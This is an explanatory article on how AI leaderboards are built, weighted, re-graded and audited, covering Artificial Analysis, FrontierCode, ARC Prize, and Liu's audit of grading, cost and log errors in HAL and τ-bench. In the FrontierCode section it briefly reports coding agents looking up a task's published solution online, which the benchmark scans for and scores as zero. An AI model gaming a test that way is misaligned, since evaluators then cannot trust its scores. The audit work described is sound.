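In version 3.0 scores from the news site Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. On version 4.0 it was one point behind. The top of the table also changed in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra when it introduced version 4.2, then put both at 53 when it announced version 4.3 later that month. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two new tests, counts for 10% of the index, and Astra beat Fable 5.1 on it by 7.1 points, or 0.7 points on the index.

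If the maintainer of a hypothetical index of four equally weighted tests replaces an easy test with a hard one, that single swap can reverse the ranking of two models.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Easy test | Hard test | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lark | 60 | 48 | 40 | 96 | 20 | 61 | 42 |
| Wren | 58 | 46 | 38 | 94 | 34 | 59 | 44 |

Lark led by two points and now trails by two. On the test that changed, Wren went from two points behind to 14 ahead. At a weight of 25%, that 16-point swing shifts the gap in the index by four points. At a weight of 5%, it would have shifted the gap by only 0.8, and Lark would have stayed ahead. A test's influence on the order also depends on how far apart it puts the models. The easy test had a quarter of the weight but contributed only half a point to Lark's lead, while the hard test, with the same weight, decides the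 ranking.

### How old models get new scores

Artificial Analysis updates the scores of models it already lists, so that a table doesn't mix versions of the index. Sometimes only the grading changes. In August 2026, it replaced the AI graders for three tests and moved another test to a corrected version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. The month before, the top three models had been within three points of each other (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

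An evaluator can't always keep using the same grader. Artificial Analysis had to replace two of its AI graders in the first half of 2026 because Google was withdrawing them.

Re-grading can also mix scores from old and new tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis re-graded agents' saved work for its separate Coding Agent Index, using the corrected tests of Terminal-Bench 4.1. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an attempt keeps its old score if the new tests can't grade it, or if the score changed only because of variation between runs of the tests. This avoids expensive new runs, but some results in the 4.1 column still come from the 4.0 tests.

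In the AA-Briefcase test, AI judges compare models' reports on business projects. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for its index when it adds the model, but the rating on the test's own page can keep changing. The researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that index totals recalculated from the displayed values can therefore differ from the official ones.

Progress over several years is harder to follow. The blogger datamager found that the best score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, even though the models had clearly improved. Artificial Analysis no longer displayed the old tables, so datamager recovered them from the Internet Archive.

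Datamager's solution was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. In a common form, a model of ability *C* is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same curve that Arena fits to votes, with a test in place of the opponent. Suppose *a* is 1 and a model's ability is 2. It would score 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 27% on a test of difficulty 3, and its estimated ability would be 2 in both cases.

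Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Artificial Analysis now uses its own version, the Progress Index, for charts over time. The method works only if some models have been run on both old and new tests. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for a model that is much better at programming than at recalling facts.

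### From SWE-Bench Pro to FrontierCode

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in both of its indices. The company's version histories list the benchmark only in the Coding Agent Index, where it appeared as SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA for about a month before DeepSWE replaced it in June 2026. The company gives no reason in the log. Datacurve had published its critical audit shortly before the change, and OpenAI published its own in July.

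In October, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Artificial Analysis had now used three different benchmarks in six months for the same third of the Coding Agent Index.

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch, a stricter standard than passing software tests. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, such as code style and whether the patch changes anything it shouldn't. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate, the rate at which a grader accepts bad patches, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

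Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. In version 2.0, a patch that passes all the blockers scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the other criteria. A model that passes the blockers on half of the tasks therefore scores between 35% and 50% overall, so the score is not the share of tasks solved.

Cognition has revised FrontierCode twice within months. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that version gives zero to any run that consulted an online source containing the solution. Version 1.1 had 150 tasks and based its main score on the hardest 100, while version 2.0 has 132 tasks. Epoch AI lists the two versions separately.

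Version 2.0 allows agents internet access and checks what they did with it, the opposite of Epoch AI's approach to SWE-bench Verified. This lets agents read documentation, as programmers do, but depends on catching every time an agent looks up the solution. An automatic scanner gives zero to runs that opened the original fix and sends less clear cases, such as fetching files from a copy of the project, to an AI judge.

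FrontierCode's results also come from different setups. For version 1.1, Cognition ran models with different scaffolds, including its own Devin, and Epoch AI charts each model at whichever reasoning effort scored best. Choosing the best of several settings favours lucky results, as choosing the best of several private variants did on Chatbot Arena. Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 with its own choice of AI judge and three attempts per task, and calls the result FrontierCode-AA 2.0 to distinguish it from Cognition's scores.

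### ARC Prize's verified results

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of interactive games.

Anyone can claim a score on ARC Prize's public tasks. Since November 2025, ARC Prize has counted a score as verified only if it has run the system itself on hidden tasks. It also has a page for community projects, but the website doesn't display self-reported scores, which ARC Prize's *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* calls "untrustworthy by design".

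In 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared systems on public and hidden tasks, and the comparison shows the reason for this caution.

| System | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's entry | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber (2020 competition winner) | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

The public tasks are somewhat easier, which could explain the smaller gaps. This difference is unlikely to explain icecuber's 22-point drop, because Greenblatt's entry did equally well on both sets.

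ARC Prize sets out its current rules in a testing policy:

- *Which models.* It tests models from trusted companies, and a commercial service must earn over $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with so many customers has good reason to build a model that works well in general.
- *How it runs them.* Each score comes from a single run that costs at most $10,000. For the 120 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2, that allows $83 per task, compared with the $2 that Scale AI first allowed on SWE-Bench Pro.
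- *When it publishes.* Results appear within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. Donors, who include AI companies, can't delay or withhold them.
- *What it does about cheating.* It can remove a result, announce publicly that it was invalid and ban the party responsible.

Outside researchers can also get a system verified if they publish all the code needed to run it. ARC Prize checks the code, runs it on the hidden tasks and accepts the score if it is within a set number of points of the score on public tasks. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. Under this rule, icecuber would have failed and Claude 3.5 would have passed.

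The 3-point limit looks too tight for 120 tasks. At a score of 38%, about what ARC Prize reported for Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2 in its 2025 results, the standard error is 4.4 points. If the tasks behave like independent draws, an honest system would fall outside the limit about half the time. Using a single run adds more random variation, which ARC Prize accepts to save money and expose the tasks less often.

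Exposure is a problem because a company that runs its model as an online service receives every question. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to keep the data, but it still calls this set "semi-private", and its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), acknowledges some risk of leakage. A separate, fully private set decides the prize competition. ARC Prize also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between public and hidden scores. A narrowing gap can be a sign of leakage, but the gap would also narrow if models could solve nearly everything.

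ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and labels their results separately. One gives every model the same minimal way of keeping notes, which makes it a fairer comparison of models under equal conditions. The other uses each company's own features for handling long conversations, which is closer to what customers can get.

### Whether private tests last longer

Artificial Analysis has also moved towards private tests. To make its index harder to game, it doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3. But hiding a test may not keep it useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably tell the best models apart, and found no meaningful difference in saturation between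 public and private ones.

They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE,

saturation index = e^(−*R*²).

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

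That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, as if a 500-question test had only about 22. If the first model scores 82% on such a test and the fifth 77%, the saturation index is 0.84, which counts as high. The ordinary standard error would make it 0.02, which counts as low. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

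The evidence about private tests is also thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from one in two to one in four, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. So the study found no sign that secrecy delays saturation, but it could easily have missed a large benefit.

Age and size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, in which more questions lead to a smaller standard error and a lower index.

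Even a firm finding that private tests saturate as fast as public ones would not show that secrecy is useless, because secrecy also protects against memorised answers. A saturated test can't separate the leading models, perhaps simply because they have all mastered the task. Scores on a contaminated test partly reflect access to the answers, but they may still be far apart, and contamination can even widen the gaps if only some models have seen the answers. Secrecy can't stop models from improving. FrontierMath is almost entirely private, and a leading model still reached 88% soon after the benchmark's second version came out.

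In the Stanford-led paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that an organisation that writes a private test, runs it and sells services to the companies it tests could favour its customers without anyone noticing. They recommend keeping a benchmark's content private but publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their model is the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

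Their case for secrecy draws on economic theory. In one model they discuss, an employer who hides the weights on several performance measures can get workers to spread their effort across all of them. By that logic, Artificial Analysis makes its index easier to target by publishing the weights. But readers need the weights to understand why two models have changed places in the ranking.

A bigger difficulty is that Truong and colleagues count the answer key and the rule for matching answers to it as content, which would stay private. Outsiders found the errors in MMLU's answer key and the faulty mathematics grader on the Open LLM Leaderboard because they could inspect both. ARC Prize hides the tasks it uses for verified scores but publishes the code that runs its evaluations, along with models' answers on the public tasks, so outsiders can at least check the software.

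## Autumn 2026: errors in the code that grades and logs agents

In the autumn of 2026, Yangze Liu of Shandong University recalculated the scores on two leaderboards that test AI agents, using code and logs the evaluators had published. The work took a few days and required no new model runs. Liu found errors in how software had graded, priced and stored the results, though none of the faulty numbers looked unusual.

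One of the two was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the launch tests, which ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks with one shared harness, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000. HAL lists the cost of each run beside its accuracy and publishes the logs. Its maintainers built the harness partly to get rid of common bugs, and in the process fixed faults in the software libraries it relies on.

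The other was τ²-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Sierra developed it from its earlier τ-bench (also written TAU-bench). HAL uses the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench as one of its nine benchmarks.

### Where errors can hide

To grade a multiple-choice question, the grader compares one answer with the key. In a τ-bench airline task, a simulated customer makes a request, such as changing a flight. The agent looks up the booking, checks the airline's policy and edits a database, and the grader then compares the database with the state it should be in. Liu points out four places where this longer process can go wrong unnoticed.

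- *Grading depends on how the agent finishes.* The grader runs when the conversation formally ends. An agent that stops in an unexpected way may never get a grade, and the harness usually stores a missing grade as a failure.
- *Logs have layers.* A call to a model passes through the scaffold, a wrapper library and the model company's own client software. Each layer can write a log entry for the same call.
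- *The grader acts too.* To work out the correct final state, it resets the database and carries out the reference solution in the environment that the agent used. Those actions can end up in the agent's log.
- *Graders change while old results stay.* A score from February and one from July may come from different grading code and still share a column.

### Test tasks among the examples

HAL had withdrawn one set of airline results before Liu's audit. Its maintainers had tested models with Few-Shot, a scaffold from τ-bench's official code repository that shows the model worked examples before each task. After paying for the runs, the maintainers used a language model to search the logs and found that the examples included test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues left the scaffold out of their analysis. A notice dated 8 December 2025 on HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page announces the removal and gives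 the reason.

It is hard to tell how much the leak raised scores. Liu's recalculation covers nine models that ran with both Few-Shot and Tool-Calling, a scaffold that HAL kept. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few-Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, but four of the nine models did worse with Few-Shot, despite the leaked tasks. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so the leak alone may not explain these gaps.

HAL's maintainers handled this case well. But the faulty examples came from the benchmark's own repository, so other teams that used the same scaffold may have published results affected by the same leak.

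### Costs counted twice

HAL's cost column is supposed to show each run's model fees. The harness records model calls with Weave, a logging library. In many runs, one call produced two entries, one for the wrapper library and, nested inside it, one for the model provider's client software. Both entries contained the same response and token count, and the harness added the two counts together.

Liu found exactly double the true usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and the correct figure in 46. The total reported cost was 36.5% too high. Of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to a log, 44 had a doubled cost. For example, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning at $149.98 for the 50 airline tasks, but the run had cost $74.99.

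HAL doubled the costs of some runs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the company behind the model. This distorted cost comparisons between agents, which a uniform doubling would have preserved. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, HAL reported the correct cost for all ten runs of one scaffold, but about twice the correct cost for most runs of the other two.

This matters because HAL highlights the agents that offer the best accuracy for their price. Suppose HAL lists agent A at 50% accuracy for $20 and agent B at 48% for $15. If HAL counted A's calls twice, A really cost $10, so it is both cheaper and more accurate than B, but the listed costs make B look like a sensible way to save money.

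The doubling is less likely to overturn conclusions based on large differences in cost. Kapoor and colleagues reported that on ScienceAgentBench, a data-analysis test, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. If HAL had doubled only one of those costs, o4-mini's true cost would have been about a tenth or two-fifths of GPT-5's, depending on which was doubled. They also found that HAL's general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than specialised ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, but this result is less secure because the doubling varied by scaffold.

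The maintainers had found the duplicate entries. According to Liu, they removed the duplicates when preparing transcripts for their own log analysis, but not when calculating costs.

### An agent that got a grade half the time

HAL tested nine models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was made for τ-bench, and HAL's team designed the Generalist to work on several benchmarks. The Generalist looked much worse. With OpenAI's o3, it solved 20% of the tasks, while Tool-Calling solved 54%. Liu looked at the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. On those tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower across the nine models together, and it scored lower with eight of the nine.

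Much of this gap came from the way the Generalist ends a conversation:

1. τ-bench grades an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, only when it formally ends. This happens if the agent hands the customer over to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.
2. The Generalist does all its work first, then sends the customer one closing message and exits.
3. If the Generalist had handed the customer over along the way, the grader had already run. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually didn't answer the closing message with a stop signal.
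4. The grader then never ran, and HAL recorded the episode as a failure.

The Tool-Calling scaffold got a grade in 98% of its episodes, and the Generalist scaffold in 51%. Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded episodes in the same version of τ-bench and graded them by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds closed.

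| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

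The correction raised every model's score, but it changed which scaffold scored higher only for Gemini. The Generalist still scores lower with seven of the nine models. The two scaffolds tie overall because the Generalist leads by 10 and 11 points with Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the remaining gaps mean little, because each Generalist score comes from 40 to 82 episodes and has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points. Liu also compared all 27 saved runs of the two scaffolds with each other and found that the correction reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

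Most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes these whenever the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Applying this rule to both scaffolds is fair, since Tool-Calling had already benefited from it, but passing these tasks doesn't show that the Generalist helped the customer. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is reliable, because all 23 newly passed episodes contain the required change.

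Liu also took τ-bench's tasks and answers as given. According to HAL's later page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The corrected figures compare the two scaffolds on equal terms, but they still include those tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues had concluded that general-purpose scaffolds are substantially less accurate than specialised ones. The airline tasks no longer support this conclusion, which now rests on their two other benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

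### The grader's actions in the agent's log

HAL also publishes a list of the actions that each agent took. In 68% of the 2,334 public airline records, that list includes actions by the grader. τ-bench adds every action in its environment to one list, and the grader carries out the reference solution in the same environment. HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent used no tools but is listed as having performed the complete reference solution.

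This error didn't change any accuracy score, but it affects researchers who use the logs to study how agents behave or to train new models. HAL publishes the logs partly for these uses. Anyone who trained a model on those 58 records would be training it on the answer key.

To measure the damage, Liu replayed the saved actions and checked whether they led to the recorded result. For tasks with at least two reference actions, they did in 70% of records. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%.

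Cleaning the logs is hard because the grader's actions usually, but not always, come last. In some Generalist episodes they are in the middle, because the scaffold sent its closing message after the grader had run. Liu's first analysis, released in September, covered only the ends of records and missed 73 Generalist episodes that had been graded. Liu posted a correction on 2 November.

### Re-grading on τ²-bench

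Sierra's τ²-bench has a command that re-grades saved conversations, so that users can compare old results with new ones after the grading code changes. Liu tested this with public files, four versions of the grader and three groups of tasks.

In release 1.0.1, Sierra corrected faults in how the software graded the banking tasks, and it did almost everything right. Sierra warned in its list of changes that banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable. It predicted that the grading fixes would only raise scores, apart from one corrected answer that could make a task fail. It also published the leaderboard as it stood before and after the correction. When Liu re-graded five of the leaderboard's files, no pass turned into a failure, which fits the prediction.

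Even so, the ranking changed. The correction reversed the order of four of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 entries. Google's Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The old grader had placed it too low, so anyone who had quoted its earlier rank now had the wrong one. They could find out why from the before-and-after tables.

When Sierra corrected airline tasks in release 1.0.0, neither its announcement nor the list of changes warned that old and new scores are not comparable. *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 announcement of a larger version of the benchmark, says that the company fixed airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits. Amazon had produced a checked version of the tasks, and Anthropic was among those who sent in corrections. The announcement mentions correcting wrong expected actions and tightening grading criteria.

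The release substantively changed the grading criteria of 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to four older files with 800 results, and 77 of the results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the four scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points, but that still reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new criteria may well be fairer, but someone who re-grades one file and compares it with an untouched one is using two different tests without knowing it.

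Re-grading the telecom tasks produced wrong scores. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and also operates the customer's tools, such as phone settings. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for one agent name. Four saved files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command left out the customer's tools, and every saved action that used them failed.

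Since release 1.0.1, the command has treated such failures as warnings and continued grading. It printed a final score for each file that was 59 to 82 points lower than the original, with one score falling from 99% to 17%. A similar file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which shows that the name check caused the error. Liu doesn't report that any of the lowered scores reached the leaderboard, so the error is mainly a risk for people who re-grade files themselves.

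### What the maintainers did

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. The maintainers reproduced all of them on their own files, added notices dated 5 October and replied on 7 October. In the cost notice, they explain the double counting and say it affects some rows more than others. On the airline page, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. In a third notice, they tell users of the logs to remove the reference actions and warn that some of these are in the middle of a record.

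The HAL team confirmed the errors five weeks after they were reported, which is quick, and its notices are specific enough to be useful. But on 3 November the original costs, scores and logs were all still in place. The team had stopped adding new models by March 2026 so that it could work on measuring agents' reliability, and it archived the code repository in July. It could still have corrected the costs without new model runs, since Liu had calculated the correct figures from HAL's own files.

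Notices on a web page also don't reach people who have already downloaded the logs or copied a number into a paper. Liu points out that on 19 October, two weeks after the date on the notices, a survey by members of the HAL group still cited HAL's cost reporting as an example of good shared infrastructure.

By 3 November, Sierra had not replied to Liu's reports about τ-bench and τ²-bench or merged a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check. No maintainer has therefore confirmed the τ²-bench findings, but Liu did publish the scripts, and the re-graded banking score for Claude Opus 4.5 matches the official 24.74%. Sierra has improved the leaderboard in one respect. Since release 2.0.0, it has shown results from the 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

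### Silent failures in RCAEval

Liu argues that simpler tests are less exposed to such errors, but they are not immune. RCAEval is a benchmark of recorded failures in web applications built from many small services. Each method being tested reads tables of measurements, such as processor load and response times, and ranks the services by how likely each is to have caused the failure. A program then scores the rankings, with no agent or conversation involved.

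Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran the published code and found two faults that made methods fail without an error message.

- *An unpinned dependency.* One method, CausalRCA, uses a function from a software library called scikit-network. RCAEval specified only a minimum version of the library, and version 0.32 removed the function. When CausalRCA then failed, the code caught the error and returned the columns of the input table in their original order, as if this were a ranking. This happened in 30 of 30 test cases with a newer version of the library and in none with an older one.
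- *Duplicated headers.* In 50 of the 125 tables for a shop application called Online Boutique, two columns had the same name. A method called CIRCA failed on these tables and also returned the column order. After Hu and colleagues removed the extra column, CIRCA's accuracy on the 50 tables rose from 22% to 82%.

They also found that RCAEval's program read a different table from the one its documentation seemed to describe. For two applications, the benchmark includes a large table of raw measurements and a reduced one. The documented number of measurements matches the reduced table, but the program used the raw one. The last two rows below show the effect of this choice.

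| Comparison | Application | As released | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCA's lead over CausalRCA (header removed) | Online Boutique | −18.4 points | +5.6 points |
| CIRCA's lead over RCD (reduced table) | Sock Shop | −9.6 points | +31.5 points |
| CIRCA's lead over RCD (reduced table) | Train Ticket | −9.1 points | +24.0 points |

Both reversals against RCD, another published method, are statistically significant before and after the change. CIRCA's 5.6-point lead over CausalRCA is not significant, so the correction removed a false result but did not establish that CIRCA is better.

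Hu and colleagues made the same mistake with the tables in their own first runs. They noticed only because one method scored far below its published score. Reproducing a known result before testing anything new is an easy safeguard, but it requires a reliable published score.

RCAEval's current release fixes the dependency and the duplicated headers. Hu and colleagues don't list a fix for the choice of table, and RCAEval's paper doesn't say which table its reported scores came from.

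### Checks that would have exposed the errors

Liu proposes several checks, most of which need only a few lines of code, and Hu and colleagues propose another. The table matches the checks with the cases.

| Check | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of episodes that received a grade | The Generalist's missing grades |
| Compare the logged usage with the usage counted once per call | HAL's doubled costs |
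| Record who performed each action | The grader's actions in HAL's logs |
| Name the version of the grader and tasks behind each score | Mixed criteria on τ²-bench's airline tasks |
| Publish scores before and after every re-grade | Changes in order on the banking and airline tasks |
| Stop a re-grade if too many replayed actions fail | The collapsed telecom scores |
| Check whether a method's ranking equals the order of its input | Both silent failures in RCAEval |

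Reporting the share of tasks graded would probably give the most benefit for the effort. If HAL had printed "30%, graded 51%" beside the Generalist, readers would have known that its true accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The same figure would help readers when maintainers drop failed cases instead of counting them as wrong. RCAEval reports 66% for the method TraceRCA on Train Ticket, but TraceRCA crashed on 17 of the 90 cases. Counting those as failures, as RCAEval's definition requires, gives 53%.

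Recording who performed each action takes more work, because the harness has to do it while the agent is running, and it would help only with future logs. For old logs, someone has to work out afterwards which actions were the grader's, and Liu's mistake in September shows how easy that is to get wrong.

Naming versions, as MTEB already does, lets readers see which scores they can compare, but not whether the software works. A pinned version of τ-bench would still have skipped the Generalist's grades every time. Pinning scikit-network would have kept CausalRCA running, but it wouldn't have removed the duplicated headers, which were in the data.

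Before-and-after tables are useful even when nobody suspects a fault. A drop from 99% to 17% in such a table would have prompted any maintainer to look for the cause. For smaller changes, the table doesn't show which version is right, so readers also need the reasons for each change. Liu also suggests attaching a file of known errors to every published set of logs, so that anyone who downloads the logs gets the warnings too.

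*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes a broader rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a report on how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

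This would probably have exposed the test tasks in the Few-Shot examples, provided the leak check covered scaffolds as well as training data. It would also have required a separate score for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, a subset that HAL now offers. But the trail mainly covers the tasks, and a benchmark with sound tasks can still have doubled costs or missing grades. To catch those errors, the trail would need to include Liu's figures on the harness.

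Ganhotra developed the rule with programming benchmarks in mind. OpenAI reported serious faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but he notes that it didn't publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other evaluators can't leave out the faulty tasks and recalculate their scores.

He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its own "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone had checked it. An audit trail would give readers some of that information, but they would still have to trust the company, because outsiders can't repeat the audit without the tasks and logs.
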